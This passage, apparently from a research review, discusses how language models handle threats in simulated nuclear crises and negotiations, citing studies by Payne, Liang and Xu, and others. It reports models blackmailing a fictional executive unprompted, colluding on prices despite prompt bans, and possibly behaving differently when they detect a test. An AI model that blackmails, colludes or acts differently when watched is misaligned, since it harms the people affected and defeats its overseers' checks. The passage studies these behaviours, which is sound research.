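GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It won six of its eight games with a deadline but lost all four without one, in which opponents learned that it would hold back and took advantage. In one game with a deadline, it did less than it threatened for 18 turns. On turn 19, with the deadline close, it launched a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted that it would keep to conventional weapons.

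Credible threats did not always keep the peace either. When Claude played itself, each side usually believed the other, yet they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, each side also found the other credible, but the game lasted 40 turns without any nuclear strikes. Being believed helps an agent only if the other side wants to avoid provoking what it believes the agent will do, and is not equally determined.

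Each model played itself only once, and there were only 21 games in all, so these patterns could partly be chance. The deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The prompts also encouraged boldness, for example by giving one leader an unpredictable personality and telling some aggressors that the opportunity might not come again.

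Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. But he cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system relied on the same logic.

### Threats that nobody asked for

Payne's models played leaders in a crisis, so threats were part of the role. A principal may worry more about an agent that makes threats while doing ordinary work. In tests Anthropic reported in 2025, language models blackmailed a fictional executive without being asked to. Smith and colleagues cite this work as evidence that leading models can resort to blackmail in hypothetical settings.

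Such tests show that a model can resort to blackmail, but not how often it would do so in real negotiations. Even a low rate could matter to a principal, because an agent that handles thousands of disputes may find damaging information in many of them, and the principal could be held responsible for what the agent does with it. Telling the agent not to make threats may not be enough. In the pricing experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for example, forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it.

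### Do the models have a threat policy?

GPT-5.2 reached a deal in nearly all of its price negotiations but never made a concession in the simulated nuclear crises. A consistent policy could produce both results, because a deal over rice always benefited both sides, whereas a concession in the crisis game brought defeat closer. A sensible policy can also become more aggressive near a deadline, when there is less future benefit to protect. A principal needs to know whether it can predict these changes before it deploys the agent.

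There is some evidence that each developer's models have lasting habits. In an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. Payne sees similar characters in the newer models that played the nuclear games. Liang and Xu found that who developed a model predicted the split between buyer and seller better than how capable the model was. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

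The prompt can matter more than the model. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, 90% of the explained variation in the split came from how patient the prompt told an agent to be. But in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, an instruction to prefer earlier profit had almost no effect. A principal therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked in one setting will work in another.

To get models to yield selectively, Oesterheld and colleagues also had to tell them to always give in to "highly effective threats" and never to silly ones. The model still had to decide which threats were which. Real threats are rarely as easy to judge as one of the prompt's examples of a threat to ignore, in which a restaurant customer demands $10,000 and threatens to destroy a meal.

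A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Some scenarios are easy to identify as tests, such as a conflict between two fictional superpowers with a numbered list of turns, or an office where an executive's secrets are in the agent's inbox. A model might be more aggressive than usual in a test because nothing real is at stake, or better behaved because its actions are likely to be checked. Researchers could look for this effect by running the same dispute in more and less realistic versions, but any difference in behaviour might also come from the changed details.

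The stakes in these experiments are artificial, even if the model doesn't recognize them as such. In the trading game, people earned about $12 on average, depending on how well they traded, while the models were only told to value their chips. When Bob's agent refuses a threat in an experiment, nobody loses $10,000, so the experiment can't show whether Bob would let the refusal stand or step in and pay.

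The largest gap is that none of these experiments measured how well a known policy of refusal deters threats. To do so, researchers would have to vary what they tell the threatener about the target's policy and count how many threats it makes. In the price negotiations, the agents sometimes knew each other's limits, but not how the other would respond to pressure. In the competition, they had no prior knowledge of each other.

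Payne's models could learn from each other's past moves, but they did so poorly. Claude's opponents had a record of how often it went further than it had announced, but they never adapted. When models underestimated how aggressive an opponent would be, they were off by an average of 135 to 179 points on the scale that ended at 1,000. Before one of GPT-5.2's surprise attacks, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, yet still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. If threateners read a target's record this badly, a consistent policy of refusal may deter fewer of them than it would in theory, unless they can see the policy itself and believe it.
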